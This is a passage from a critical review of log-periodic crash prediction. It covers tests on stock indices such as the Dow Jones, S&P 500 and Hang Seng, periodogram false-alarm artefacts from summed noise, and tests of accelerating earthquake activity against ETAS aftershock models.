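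The GARCH model also has a more basic flaw in that it produces too few crashes. Only two of 10,000 simulated centuries contained three falls of more than 22 percent, whereas the real Dow Jones had three in less than a century. The model is wrong about extreme markets whether or not prices oscillate before crashes, so rejecting it again provides little evidence about oscillations.

In the test on fifty random 400-week windows of the Dow Jones, which does not rely on GARCH, all six qualifying windows came from the periods before the crashes of 1929, 1962 and 1987. This seems to provide the link with crashes that the GARCH test does not establish, but many of the windows overlap. Their approximate end dates include 1928, 1929, 1984, 1985 and 1986. Two windows that end a year apart share 87 percent of their data, so if one qualifies, the other probably will too. The six windows therefore cover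 only three separate periods, and the acceptance ranges came from two of those.

The new evidence is therefore the 1962 market decline, which the researchers say they had not known about. It is a marginal case. Its exponent of 0.83, frequency of 13 and transition time of 14 years are all toward the upper end of their ranges. The market fell by about 30 percent over three months, more slowly than in 1929 or 1987, and the fitted critical time was quite inaccurate. One success is encouraging, but it cannot establish a rate of true or false alarms.

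### Feigenbaum's test of daily changes

James Feigenbaum, an economist who had helped propose the pattern in 1996, published a more sceptical test in 2001. *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* starts from the problem that Nelson and Kang had found with trends. The logarithm of the S&P 500 has a 0.9994 correlation with its value the day before, so a regression on price levels can easily fit curves to what is really a random walk. The correlation between successive daily changes is only about 0.15. If the expected log price follows the LPPL curve, the expected daily changes must follow the day-to-day differences of that curve, so the oscillations should be detectable in the daily changes as well.

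Feigenbaum fitted a regression to 1,958 daily changes from January 1980 through September 1987. It included the accelerating and oscillating terms, a constant growth rate, and allowances for weekends and holidays. The regression accounted for 1.7 percent of the variation in the changes, compared with about 98 percent for his fits to price levels. A low figure is normal for daily returns, so the question was whether the oscillating term was larger than chance would produce.

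Its t-statistic, the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error, was 4.5 in size. Standard tables would give this a p-value far below 0.001, but they make no allowance for changing volatility or for the search over critical times and frequencies. Feigenbaum therefore simulated 20 random walks with the same average change and variance as the index. One of them produced a t-statistic at least as large. He reported a p-value of 0.05, using the plain fraction. The rank formula gives

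p = (1 + 1) / (1 + 20) = 2/21 ≈ 0.095

so the result just misses the 5 percent threshold. The accelerating term did worse, with six of the 20 simulations at least as extreme, or a p-value of 7/21.

He then removed the data after early June 1986. In five of 20 simulations, the oscillating term was at least as strong as in the real data, which gives a p-value of 6/21, or about 0.29. The best fit put the critical time at 19 June 1986, two weeks after the data ended and 16 months before the crash. When he kept the critical time and frequency from the full data, 14 of 20 simulations had a larger t-statistic than the real data.

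Twenty simulations are too few for firm conclusions. With one success in 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 0.1 to 25 percent. The simulated random walks also lacked the volatility clustering of real prices. The test shows that the evidence from daily changes is much weaker than a plot of the fitted curve suggests, but it doesn't rule out the oscillations.

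In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Sornette and Johansen reply that Feigenbaum discarded the most informative part of the data, because the last 15 percent of the record matters most near a critical point. The formula supports this claim, since with an exponent of 0.33 the accelerating part is about five times as steep one month before the critical time as one year before it. Feigenbaum did not check whether his truncated test could have detected a real LPPL signal in noise of that size, so its failure to find one may reflect low power.

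The reply has a drawback for forecasting, however. The proponents' own paper, *Crashes as Critical Points*, had tested how early the method works by ending the data sooner. The fits began to settle on the right date about a year before the 1987 crash, but only about four months before the 1929 crash. Even with all the data, the search returned several possible dates.

In *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, Feigenbaum (2001) replies that he wanted to know whether the oscillations were present throughout the period, as the theory requires. He adds that other researchers also drop the final points before a crash, sometimes several months of data.

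Sornette and Johansen had also accused him of a double standard, since he dismissed their GARCH result for ruling out only one model and then relied on a single random walk himself. He replies that rejecting GARCH eliminates only one of countless models, whereas failing to reject a random walk shows that a very simple process can produce the observed pattern. This is a good argument about who has the burden of proof, but more simulations and a check of the test's power would strengthen it.

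### Which fits count

Feigenbaum also looked for the pattern where no crash followed. From a list of falls in the S&P 500 between 1962 and 1998, he randomly picked one of roughly 1 percent, a drop of 0.84 percent in early December 1985. The longer LPPL formula fitted the preceding year and a half with an R-squared of 0.944, slightly higher than the 0.932 it reached for the period before the large fall of October 1974.

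Sornette and Johansen dismiss this example because its exponent is 3.53 and their theory requires one below 1, so they would never have treated the fit as a warning. Their objection is fair because the limit follows from the theory and they had already published it. Feigenbaum's example still confirms that a close fit alone means little. He found the same for 1987 itself, where he obtained two solutions. The slightly better fit had an exponent of 1.06 and a frequency of magnitude 2.24, and Sornette and Johansen reject it too.

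The method therefore depends on its parameter limits, and these have varied. The GARCH test accepted exponents from 0.45 to 0.85 and frequencies from 4 to 14. A test on Hong Kong shares accepted exponents from 0.1 to 0.8 and frequencies from 6 to 9. According to Brée and Joseph, by 2003 Johansen was giving ranges of 0.15 to 0.51 for the exponent and 4.8 to 7.9 for the frequency, which would exclude the 1929 and 1987 fits used in the GARCH test. Some of the variation is legitimate, because the studies use different versions of the formula and fit either prices or their logarithms. But the method's proponents have also disagreed with one another. *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent*, a reply to Johansen by former collaborators, defends dropping the requirement that the exponent be below 1.

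An outsider cannot easily repeat the selection, because Sornette and Johansen offer guidelines but write that they are "obviously not going to divulge our technique" for predicting crashes. Feigenbaum objects that nobody can independently test a method whose details are secret, and that includes testing it on surrogate data.

### Nine alarms in Hong Kong

The proponents' most impressive result comes from the Hang Seng index of Hong Kong shares. Sornette and Johansen fitted the formula to 1.5-year windows between about 1980 and 1999, moving the window forward one trading week at a time. An alarm required an exponent and frequency within their limits, a negative B, and similar results from neighbouring windows. They found nine alarms. The last column of the table compares these alarms with the crashes identified by Brée and Joseph, who require a peak with no higher value in the previous 262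 weekdays and a fall of 25 percent within the next 60.

| Alarm | What followed | Sornette and Johansen's verdict | Crash by Brée and Joseph's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Sep 1981 | Fall of about 30% | Hit | Yes |
| May 1984 | Fall of about 30% | Hit | No |
| Mar–Apr 1985 | No large fall | False alarm | No |
| Aug–Oct 1987 | Fall of about 50% | Hit | Yes |
| Apr–May 1989 | Fall of about 35% | Hit | Yes |
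| Jul–Sep 1991 | One-day fall of about 7% | False alarm | No |
| May–Jul 1992 | Fall of about 15% | Marginal | No |
| Oct–Nov 1993 | Fall of about 20% | Marginal | Yes |
| Jul–Sep 1997 | Fall of about 35% | Hit | Yes |

Sornette and Johansen count the marginal cases as false alarms, which leaves five hits. They also acknowledge missing a fall of about 25 percent in 1990, which brings the number of crashes to six. To score this record, they divide the 20 years into 120 two-month periods and ask how often nine randomly placed alarms would hit five of the six crash periods.

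The answer comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. There are C(6,5) ways to choose five of the six crash periods and C(114,4) ways to choose four of the 114 others, out of C(120,9) ways to choose nine periods:

P = C(6,5) × C(114,4) / C(120,9) = 6 × 6,672,876 / (1.046 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻⁶

That is 3.8 in a million. Random alarms would score 9 × 6/120, or 0.45 hits on average.

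The probability stays low even with quite large changes to the count. With five more missed crashes, Sornette and Johansen obtain 2.5 in 10,000. Brée and Joseph's rule also gives six crashes and five hits, though it removes 1984 and adds the peak of January 1994. Some alarms lasted long enough to fall in two calendar periods, so the nine alarms together fall in 16 of the 120 periods. Counting all 16 as alarms raises the probability of at least five hits to about 1.3 in 10,000.

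The assumption of random placement is harder to defend. The method sounds an alarm only when the price has been rising at an accelerating rate, and under a definition like Brée and Joseph's, a crash can begin only at a high point. A crude rule that sounded an alarm after any steep rise would also do better than random dates. A suitable null model would keep the Hang Seng's booms and volatility and remove only the log-periodic oscillations.

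Feigenbaum suggests another explanation, that the selection rules may exclude windows containing a large fall, so the alarms may simply mark quiet stretches. Large falls came about every 2.5 years in Hong Kong, so another would often follow soon after a quiet stretch. This effect is probably too weak to explain the whole record. Even if the falls were perfectly regular and every alarm came after 18 quiet months, the next fall would land in a given two-month period about one time in six. The probability of five or more hits in nine alarms would then be about 1 percent.

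A more serious problem is that the alarms were retrospective: Sornette and Johansen already knew the history of the index when they ran the scan. They based their limits on earlier studies of major crashes, and they support the limit on frequency with eight Hang Seng bubbles, including those of 1987, 1989 and 1997. Three of the five hits therefore come from crashes that helped to justify the rule. However, they say they did not know about the 1981 crash, which makes it better evidence, although by Brée and Joseph's dating the index had peaked about three weeks before that alarm began. A hit also did not require the fitted critical time to be right, so the record is evidence that the method may identify dangerous periods, but not that it can date a crash.

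### Later tests and a reply

In 2006 Chang and Feigenbaum published a Bayesian comparison of the LPPL model with a random walk, using the S&P 500 before the 1987 crash. According to Brée and Joseph, Chang and Feigenbaum added noise and a steady upward drift to the LPPL curve to calculate how probable each daily price change was under each model. The LPPL version did no better than the random walk. Brée and Joseph do not find this surprising, because the comparison uses only the curve's predicted change from one day to the next. If the price is already far above the curve, nothing in this version pulls it back. By the time Brée and Joseph wrote, proponents had developed a version that does, in *A Consistent Model of 'Explosive' Financial Bubbles With Mean-Reversing Residuals* (2009).

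Brée and Joseph's own study covers the Hang Seng from 1970 to 2008, and Johansen gave them his fitting program. Their rule identified 11 crashes. Before seven of them, the best acceptable fit had parameters within Johansen's published ranges. One of the seven began in October 2007, after the ranges were published. These results give some support for the pattern, but Brée and Joseph fitted only the periods before crashes, so their study provides a detection rate of seven out of 11 and no false positive rate.

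They also found choices in the fitting that a surrogate test would have to reproduce. In four of the eight Hong Kong cases that they re-examined, the proponents had started the fit between two months and just over three years after the lowest point following the previous crash. Only two of these cases had a clear reason for the later start, such as a long flat period before the rise began. The error of the fit was also highly sensitive to small changes in ω, so a search could easily stop at the wrong frequency, which matters because the frequency helps to decide whether a fit is a warning.

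Brée and Joseph also cite an earlier study by Graf von Bothmer and Meister of three-year windows of the Dow Jones between 1912 and 2000. The earlier study used a version of the method that respects the theory, requiring the hazard rate to stay positive and the frequency to lie between 7 and 13. It identified only 65 of the 229 windows that were followed by a crash within a year, missing almost three quarters of them.

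In their 2011 reply, Sornette and colleagues accepted several of these criticisms. They recommended fitting many windows with different starting dates, keeping a set of good fits instead of a single best one, and searching the parameters broadly before refining them. For a new test on synthetic data, they built an LPPL curve with a critical time at day 300, kept the first 240 days and added noise. They repeated this 200 times for each of two kinds of noise and selected the ten best fits to every series. The estimated critical times averaged about day 296, with a standard deviation of about 20 days.

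This positive control shows that the procedure can recover a real critical time, but it cannot measure false alarms. The noise may also have made the test too easy. Sornette and colleagues drew the noise from two standard distributions, but they note elsewhere in the reply that deviations from fits to real data persist from day to day. Persistent deviations can look like extra oscillations.

### Forecasts made in advance

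The method's failures are difficult to count afterwards. In the theory, tc is only the most probable time of a crash, and a bubble can end without one, so a pattern with no crash after it can count as a soft landing. Sornette and colleagues also restrict the model to crashes that grow out of bubbles and attribute about a third of large market falls to outside events, so a crash with no pattern before it can count as an outside shock.

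On 17 September 1997, Johansen and Sornette registered a prediction with the French patent office that there would be market turmoil at the end of October. On 27 October, US shares had their largest one-day loss since 1987. Sornette and Johansen report a 400 percent profit from options bought based on the forecast, yet *Crashes as Critical Points* says that the crash "did not really occur" and treats this as consistent with the theory.

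The other forecast was for a crash in Japanese government bonds in 1995. Based on the fitted curve, critics had expected it in August, but no crash had come by then. Johansen later argued that a subsequent fall was large enough to qualify. In *Reply to Johansen's comment*, Laloux and Potters dispute this way of validating a forecast after the event, and ask whether log-periodic oscillations should also have preceded a comparable rise in the bonds.

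A prospective test can prevent such arguments if it defines success beforehand. In November 2009, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues began *The Financial Bubble Experiment* with forecasts for three assets, and they added a fourth in December. They kept the documents secret but published a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. On 3 May 2010 they released the documents with their own analysis of the outcomes. A second volume (2010) identified seven bubbles and gave likely end dates for four of them, and a third (2010) covered 27 bubbles.

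The design guards against hindsight and selective reporting, because the researchers could not adjust the forecasts after seeing the prices and committed to reporting every case, successful or not. The experiment's hypotheses are that bubbles can be diagnosed before they end, and that forecasts of their end are better than chance. The first is hard to score because, as the experiment's documents note, there is no agreed working definition of a bubble. The second needs a precise definition of an ending, because the model allows a smooth change of regime as well as a crash.

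It also needs more than four forecasts. If each forecast window had a one-in-four chance of containing a suitable turning point anyway, three or more of the four forecasts would succeed by luck about 5 percent of the time, so even a nearly perfect score would be borderline. The chance rate has to be estimated by applying the same scoring rule to random dates or synthetic prices.

Recent work has only partly adopted such tests. Jeevanige and colleagues used control series in 2026, but their simulated networks have no traders or market crashes. The LPPL diagnostic in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, also from 2026, would be easier to interpret alongside the share of GARCH series and of quiet periods in real markets that trigger the same alarm.

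## Oscillations produced by smoothing, summing and fitting

A log-periodic oscillation can come from the analysis instead of the data. In earthquake research, Johansen and Sornette themselves, with three co-authors, traced this problem to two ordinary steps, adding up noisy data and sampling them at a changing rate.

### How summing creates a wave

Random noise has equal power at every frequency, on average. In a running total of the noise, fast fluctuations largely cancel while slow ones build up, so the power at angular frequency ω becomes proportional to 1/ω². The slowest waves therefore dominate, but a record can't contain a wave much longer than itself. Huang, Johansen and colleagues (1999), in *Artifactual log-periodicity in finite size data*, calculate that for a record of length u the most likely frequency is

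f ≈ 1.5/u

or about one and a half cycles per record, whatever its length. They note that Slutzky had found in 1937 that summing and smoothing random series makes them oscillate.

This wave is periodic in time if the data are evenly spaced in time, and log-periodic if they are evenly spaced in the logarithm of time, as aftershocks roughly are. The rate of aftershocks falls approximately as 1/t, where t is the time since the main earthquake (Omori's law), so about as many occur between day 1 and day 10 as between day 10 and day 100.

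Data that become denser toward an event have the same effect. After the 1995 Kobe earthquake, researchers used bottles of local mineral water with known production dates to reconstruct how the groundwater had changed before the earthquake. Shops had already sold most of the older bottles, so the samples became more frequent as the earthquake approached.

Smoothing can also create the pattern. Huang and colleagues estimated the exponent of Omori's law in a moving window that always contained the same number of aftershocks. Synthetic series with a constant exponent produced log-periodic oscillations, whose frequency fell as the window grew. A real oscillation should keep its frequency, so varying the window size is a useful check. In a simulation with true log-periodicity, the frequency was stable for windows of 60 to more than 400 events. In the aftershocks of the 1986 North Palm Springs earthquake,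 the frequency fell as the window grew, as it did in the synthetic series with a constant exponent.

### The Lomb periodogram and its false alarms

Researchers usually look for log-periodicity with the Lomb periodogram, which measures the strength of waves in unevenly spaced data. They subtract a fitted power law, replace time with x = ln(tc − t), and calculate for each frequency

P(ω) = (1/2σ²) { [Σ y cos ω(x − τ)]² / Σ cos² ω(x − τ) + [Σ y sin ω(x − τ)]² / Σ sin² ω(x − τ) }

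Here y stands for the deviations from the power law, σ² is their variance, and the shift τ makes the result independent of where x starts. A high peak means a wave of that frequency accounts for much of the variance.

Noise produces peaks too. The false-alarm probability, as *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* (2017) defines it, is the probability that data without a signal would produce a peak of similar height through a chance alignment of errors. If the noise is Gaussian and each value is independent of the others, the height at any one frequency exceeds z with probability e^(−z). The probability that this happens at one or more of M independent frequencies is

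P = 1 − (1 − e^(−z))^M

so M corrects for the look-elsewhere effect. A peak of height 7.5 among 27 frequencies has a false-alarm probability of about 0.015.

This formula fails badly on summed data. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 series of 100 event times from a pure power law, took running totals, and analysed the deviations from a fitted power law. Using the formula, they found an oscillation significant at the 1 percent level in 99.4 percent of the series, whereas a valid test would have found one in about 1 percent.

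The height of 7.5 comes from a real case, the Loma Prieta earthquake of October 1989 in California. In 1995 Sornette and Sammis reported log-periodic oscillations before it in a running total of Benioff strain, which is proportional to the square root of each earthquake's energy. A power-law fit gave a date of 1990.3 ± 4.1 years for the main earthquake, and adding oscillations changed this to 1989.9 ± 0.8 years.

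In *Re-examination of log-periodicity observed in the seismic precursors*, Huang, Saleur and Sornette repeated the analysis on 1,000 surrogate sequences with no built-in log-periodicity. The surrogates' times and magnitudes followed smoothed versions of the real distributions, and the largest earthquake, the second largest and so on were in the same positions as in the real sequence. About a quarter of the surrogates fitted the oscillating curve more closely than the real data did, a p-value of about 0.25. The height of the real peak was almost exactly the most common height among the surrogates.

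The accurate date was also unremarkable, because the data ended in 1988 and a fitted critical time has to come later, usually not much later. Dates fitted to the surrogates ranged from 1988 to 1995, and the most common was 1990.5. Adding oscillations to the fitted formula slightly narrowed the spread of these dates, although the surrogates contained none, so a better date is not evidence that the oscillations are real. The three researchers concluded that Loma Prieta alone could not support the 1995 claim, which Sornette had helped to make.

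The evidence from aftershocks was only a little stronger. Huang and colleagues examined 27 sequences from southern California. Seven had higher frequencies than summed noise typically produces and six had higher peaks, but none had both. Some further comparisons showed weak signs of a real oscillation, but the researchers thought that confirming or ruling it out would take better data with about ten times as many events.

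### Noise with memory and large extremes

The false-alarm formula assumes independent Gaussian noise. In *Statistical Significance of Periodicity and Log-Periodicity with Heavy-Tailed Correlated Noise*, Zhou and Sornette call this assumption "almost always wrong" in practice. They simulated other kinds of noise, usually generating 50,000 series of 100 points for each setting, and recorded the highest peak in each series.

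Very large extremes made false alarms rarer, because a few huge values dominate such a series and they rarely form a wave. Persistence made false alarms more common, because its slow chance swings produce tall peaks at low frequencies. For example, two peaks in the Kobe groundwater data had a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 10,000 under the standard formula. Zhou and Sornette estimate that it would be 10 to 20 percent if the noise had strong long-range persistence. They do not show that the Kobe noise had such persistence, and they still consider the case for log-periodicity there strong.

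Zhou and Sornette applied the periodogram to GARCH returns and got almost the same false-alarm rates after shuffling the returns to remove volatility clustering. GARCH is therefore hardly a stricter test than independent noise with the same extremes, as long as the analyst studies returns and not prices.

Astronomers have the same problem when they search starlight for planets and stellar rotation. *Studies in Astronomical Time Series Analysis* (2026) warns that slow, non-periodic variation creates peaks that "may seduce the eager period hunter". Ejaz, Dodson-Robinson and Haley (2025), in *Red noise-based false alarm thresholds for astrophysical periodograms*, fit a red-noise model to the periodogram and use it to set a different threshold at each frequency. In brightness measurements of one rotating star, every spurious low-frequency peak passed the usual thresholds, but only true rotation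 signals passed the red-noise thresholds.

### Do daily prices escape the problem?

A stock price is a running total of daily changes, so Feigenbaum suggested that a random walk could produce log-periodic patterns. Sornette and Johansen reply in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that summing creates false log-periodicity only when sampling accelerates toward the critical time. Markets report prices at regular intervals, so in logarithmic time the prices crowd together at the end farthest from the crash. Of 500 daily prices before a critical date, the first 90 percent occupy only about 37 percent of the logarithmic range, so the noise lacks the even logarithmic spacing that the mechanism requires.

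They also cite a simulation by Huang and colleagues in which summing destroyed a real oscillation. It used ten series of 30 points, spaced at random intervals that did not shorten over time. The oscillation was clear in the local slope of the data but disappeared from the running total. This shows that summing can hide a real signal, but it does not rule out a random walk producing a false one. The original paper says only that other kinds of sampling "might well not" produce one.

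Graf v. Bothmer, in *Significance of log-periodic signatures in cumulative noise*, tested this with 1,000 random walks of 500 evenly spaced steps. In logarithmic time, high peaks were much more common at low frequencies than at high ones, so the standard formula is unreliable for prices even when they are sampled regularly. The paper also derives a version of the periodogram in which a random walk has the same chance of a high peak at every frequency.

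The new version gave an ambiguous result for the S&P 500's decline after August 2000, in which Sornette and Zhou had reported log-periodic oscillations. When the search covered frequencies up to 10 cycles per unit of logarithmic time, 12 of 203 two-year windows (5.9 percent) had a peak as high as the one in that decline. When the search extended to about 40 cycles, 27.6 percent of simulated random walks had such a peak. Graf v. Bothmer argues that the 10-cycle limit must be justified in advance.

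Even the 5.9 percent is probably too favourable. Graf v. Bothmer tried several starting dates for the window after the 2000 peak and kept the best, but did not repeat this search for the other windows. The 203 windows also overlap so much that they cover only about nine separate two-year periods.

Zhou and Sornette defend the stock market evidence by comparing the highest peak in a periodogram with the second highest. If the noise is independent, a ratio above about 3 is significant at the 1 percent level, and many published market periodograms reach it. If the noise is strongly persistent, the ratio must be about 5 to be as significant. Zhou and Sornette consider such persistence unrealistic because daily returns are barely correlated, but the published periodograms use detrended prices, which are far more persistent than returns.

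An analyst who takes the trend and the critical time from a log-periodic fit is using values already chosen to make the deviations from the trend look like a wave. Graf v. Bothmer reports Feigenbaum's objection that a periodogram of those deviations is not independent evidence.

### Counting the cycles

Summed noise typically produces about one and a half cycles, so researchers often require more. The length of a record in logarithmic time is

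Δ = ln[(tc − t₁)/(tc − t₂)]

where t₁ and t₂ are the times of the first and last data points. The number of cycles is then

N = ωΔ/2π

With ω = 2π, N equals Δ, and three cycles require (tc − t₁)/(tc − t₂) to be at least e³, or about 20. For example, data that end one month before the critical time must start about 20 months before it. An analyst who starts at the same point but stops two months before the critical time has only ln 10, or about 2.3, cycles. Waiting for the third cycle halves the remaining warning time from two months to one.

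*A case study of speculative financial bubbles*, which examines South African shares, states that three oscillations are generally enough to rule out most types of noise. It reports significant log-periodicity in 25 of 45 price series, only five of which were also accelerating strongly enough to count as bubbles. *Detection of Chinese Stock Market Bubbles with LPPLS Confidence Indicator* (2019) sets a lower threshold, requiring (ω/π)Δ to be at least 2.5 to separate real signals from noise. This formula counts half-cycles, so the threshold is only 1.25 full cycles, fewer than summed noise typically produces. Huang and colleagues found that even 2.5 full cycles had a probability of around 10 percent in their simulations.

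The count is also sensitive to the fitted critical time. If the fit in the example above puts the critical time 0.1 units after the last data point instead of 1 unit, the ratio becomes 19.1/0.1 and the same data appear to contain 5.3 cycles. A higher fitted ω also inflates the count.

### A four-part test on simulated networks

The count matters in the simulations of Jeevanige and colleagues, which tested whether log-periodic fits can predict the collapse of a communication network. Some of their series followed the LPPL formula, with added noise and a daily cycle. The method estimated the critical time of these series to within about six steps, from as far as 400 steps away.

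But the control series showed that neither a high R-squared nor a count of three cycles is enough by itself. The count was also erratic. Most pure power laws reached three cycles, but the one the paper presents as an example had only about 0.4.

Their combined test has four requirements:

1. The fit contains at least three cycles.
2. The deviations from a power law have a Lomb peak with a false-alarm probability of 0.001 or less.
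3. Adding the oscillation explains at least 10 percent of the variance that the power law leaves over.
4. An F-statistic, which compares the improvement in fit with the number of added parameters, is at least 10.

Every true log-periodic series passed. Of the five control families, the cycle count excluded the logistic (S-shaped) and exponential curves, and the other requirements excluded the power laws and the noise.

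In a second simulation, collapse arose within the network itself. Six nodes with limited capacity handled traffic, and as the load slowly rose, failing nodes passed their traffic to their neighbours. Jeevanige and colleagues allowed no false alarms and required three positive windows in a row for a warning. The log-periodic method gave no warning before any of the 12 collapses. Indicators of critical slowing down gave a warning before three, and a classifier trained on earlier simulated collapses gave a warning before all 12, on average 334 steps ahead. The log-periodic fits typically contained about 0.6 cycles, so an operator who checked the count would have known not to rely on them.

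All of this evidence comes from synthetic data. The second simulation models only one way a network can fail, and it had no built-in log-periodicity for the method to find. The classifier had the advantage of training on collapses of the same kind.

The four-part test's perfect score may also depend on its controls. Jeevanige and colleagues do not report choosing the thresholds on one group of control families and checking them on another, and they advise recalibrating the cycle threshold for each field. Four of the five control families are smooth curves and the fifth is pure noise, so none are random walks. The second requirement relies on the standard false-alarm formula, which is least reliable for random walks and other summed noise. Anyone applying the test to stock prices or earthquake totals would first need to measure how often such series pass.

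## Accelerating earthquake activity before large earthquakes

The log-periodic curve that Sornette and Sammis fitted to activity before the Loma Prieta earthquake refines the simpler claim that moderate earthquakes over a wide region release energy faster and faster in the years before a large one. Seismologists call this accelerating moment release, after the seismic moment, a measure of an earthquake's size. In *An Observational Test of the Critical Earthquake Concept* (1998), Bowman, Ouillon and colleagues, including Sornette and Sammis, turned the claim into a repeatable procedure. They reported acceleration before all eight earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more along California's San Andreas fault system since 1950.

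### Measuring the acceleration

In this theory, a large earthquake is a critical point, like the sudden agreement among traders in the log-periodic model of crashes. At first, stress varies sharply from place to place, so a rupture soon reaches a patch with too little stress and stops. Each smaller earthquake evens out the stress over a somewhat larger area, so later ruptures can run further. Activity should therefore follow a power law up to the main shock, the largest earthquake of the sequence.

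Bowman and colleagues measured activity by the cumulative Benioff strain, the same running total as in the Loma Prieta study:

ε(t) = Σ √E(i), summed over the energies E(i) of all earthquakes up to time t

Energy grows about 32-fold with each unit of magnitude, so its square root grows about 5.6-fold. One magnitude 6.5 earthquake adds as much to the total of the square roots as 32 magnitude 4.5 earthquakes, so a few moderate earthquakes can determine the shape of the whole curve.

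The researchers fitted this total with a straight line and with a power law:

ε(t) = A + B(tc − t)^m

They set tc to the known date of the main shock and A to the total strain including the main shock. B had to be negative and m had to lie between 0 and 0.8, because a curve with m closer to 1 looks almost straight. Their test statistic was

C = (root-mean-square error of the power law) / (root-mean-square error of the straight line)

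Steady activity gives a C near 1, and accelerating activity gives a lower value. All eight earthquakes had a C of 0.7 or less, and the researchers then used 0.7 as the threshold for a detection.

C depends on which earthquakes enter the total, and the method left much of that choice open. Bowman and colleagues widened a circle around the epicentre in steps and kept the radius with the lowest C. They began the record anywhere from 2 to 79 years before the main shock, without giving a rule. They usually counted earthquakes down to two magnitude units below the main shock, but went lower where they considered the catalogue complete. For the Kern County earthquake of 1952, they went back to 1910, counted only earthquakes of at least magnitude 5.5, and found the best fit within 325 km. Within 600 km, the total rose almost in a straight line.

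The researchers knew that searching for the best circle might find acceleration in random data, so they tried the search on 1,000 synthetic catalogues. Each had 100 earthquakes at random places and times, followed by a main shock at the centre. The best circle had a C below 0.7 in slightly under half of the catalogues. The chance that eight random catalogues would all give such a result is therefore about (1/2)⁸, or 0.004, and the researchers rejected the null model with more than 99 percent confidence.

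That figure is far too favourable. The synthetic search varied only the radius, whereas the real one apparently also varied the start date and magnitude range. Multiplying the probabilities assumes the eight results are independent, but the circles can overlap, so one burst of earthquakes can contribute to several accelerations. The random catalogues also contained no aftershocks, which make up more than half of a real catalogue.

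### Deceleration before the same earthquakes

In *Improved tests reveal that the accelerating moment release hypothesis is statistically insignificant*, Hardebeck, Felzer and Michael (2008) began with a check that needs no synthetic data. If a search is flexible enough to find acceleration where there is none, it should also find deceleration. They searched the same catalogue again, this time requiring m to be at least 1 so that the curve flattened toward the main shock, and found deceleration before all eight earthquakes, each time with a C below 0.7.

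| Main shock | Acceleration: radius (km) | Acceleration: years | Deceleration: radius (km) | Deceleration: years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kern County, 1952 | 325 | 42 | 720 | 14 |
| Borrego Mountain, 1968 | 240 | 10 | 800 | 15 |
| San Fernando, 1971 | 100 | 4 | 420 | 21 |
| Coalinga, 1983 | 175 | 3 | 140 | 12 |
| Superstition Hills, 1987 | 275 | 6 | 160 | 9 |
| Loma Prieta, 1989 | 200 | 79 | 300 | 7 |
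| Landers, 1992 | 150 | 22 | 120 | 49 |
| Northridge, 1994 | 73 | 2 | 120 | 6 |

Whether earthquake activity appears to accelerate can depend on when the record starts. The San Fernando area had few earthquakes between 1956 and 1968. A record that starts in 1967 opens at the end of this quiet spell and appears to accelerate, while one that starts in 1950 has the quiet spell in its later part and appears to decelerate. Two other groups had reported acceleration before the magnitude 9 Sumatra earthquake of December 2004, but this similarly depends on where two magnitude 7.9 earthquakes from June 2000 fall in the record. They come near the end of a record that begins in 1980 and near the start of one that begins in 2000.

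The comparison is not quite even because Hardebeck and colleagues left A free, which makes a low C easier to reach. They had to do this because a curve that must climb to a total including the main shock cannot flatten. But when Bowman and colleagues freed both A and m, their own best fits for Kern County and Landers showed deceleration. They attributed this to the small number of earthquakes and kept the constraints.

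A collection of successful cases can mislead even without such a flexible search. Hardebeck and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Reasenberg and Matthews of 32 main shocks in California and Japan. Activity rose significantly before four of them, fell significantly before three, and did not change significantly before the other 25. Someone who published only the four rises would seem to have found a precursor.

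### A null model with aftershocks

The opposite-pattern check cannot tell whether acceleration is more common before real main shocks than ordinary seismicity would make it. That takes a null model with realistic clustering. The standard one is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, which Ogata introduced in 1988. In this model every earthquake can trigger others, which can trigger more in turn. The expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

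λ(t) = μ + Σ n(M(i)) g(t − t(i)), summed over all earlier earthquakes i

Here μ is a background rate and n(M) is the average number of aftershocks that an earthquake of magnitude M triggers directly. The function g spreads these aftershocks over time by Omori's law. Fuller versions also spread them over space. The number of aftershocks grows with magnitude:

n(M) = K × 10^(α(M − M₀))

M₀ is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue. Each new earthquake gets a random magnitude from the Gutenberg-Richter law, under which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. This magnitude doesn't depend on the size of the triggering earthquake, so an aftershock is occasionally larger than the earthquake that triggered it.

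*Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?* (Prabowo, Lippiello and colleagues, 2026) uses K = 0.038, α = 0.8 and M₀ = 3, which earlier work matched to southern California. With these values, a magnitude 5 earthquake directly triggers about 1.5 aftershocks on average, and a magnitude 7 earthquake about 60. Roughly one new earthquake in 130 reaches magnitude 5, so about one magnitude 5 earthquake in 90 directly triggers another at least as large. Seismologists afterwards call the first one a foreshock, although the model contains no process that prepares for the larger earthquake.

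Such a model can still produce acceleration before large earthquakes. A moderate earthquake raises the rate for days or years, and each additional earthquake has some chance of being large. Large earthquakes therefore tend to come in busy periods, and an analyst looking back from a large earthquake will often see a quiet period followed by a busy one. The search over circles and start dates then selects the combination for which this increase looks most like a power law.

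### Four kinds of synthetic catalogue

For the main test, Hardebeck and colleagues used earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above in California and Nevada from 1950 to 2005. Only 15 main shocks reached magnitude 6.5, so they lowered the minimum to 6, which gave them 42. They first checked that C was unrelated to the magnitude of the main shock, so including the smaller ones was unlikely to dilute the signal.

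They also replaced case-by-case decisions with a fixed search. The search covered every radius from 20 to 1,000 km in steps of 20 km, and every starting year from 1950 to the year before the main shock. For a main shock in 2000, 50 radii and 50 starting years give 2,500 windows. They ran the same search on every synthetic main shock.

| Synthetic catalogues | Properties kept from the real catalogue | More acceleration in the real data? |
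|---|---|---|
| Random times and places (10 catalogues) | Number of earthquakes, magnitudes | Yes, above 95% confidence |
| Random times, real places (10) | Number, magnitudes, locations | Yes, above 95% confidence |
| ETAS, magnitudes from the Gutenberg-Richter law (20) | Regional background rates, clustering in space and time | Not significantly |
| ETAS, magnitudes drawn from the real catalogue (20) | Regional background rates, clustering, observed magnitudes | Not significantly |

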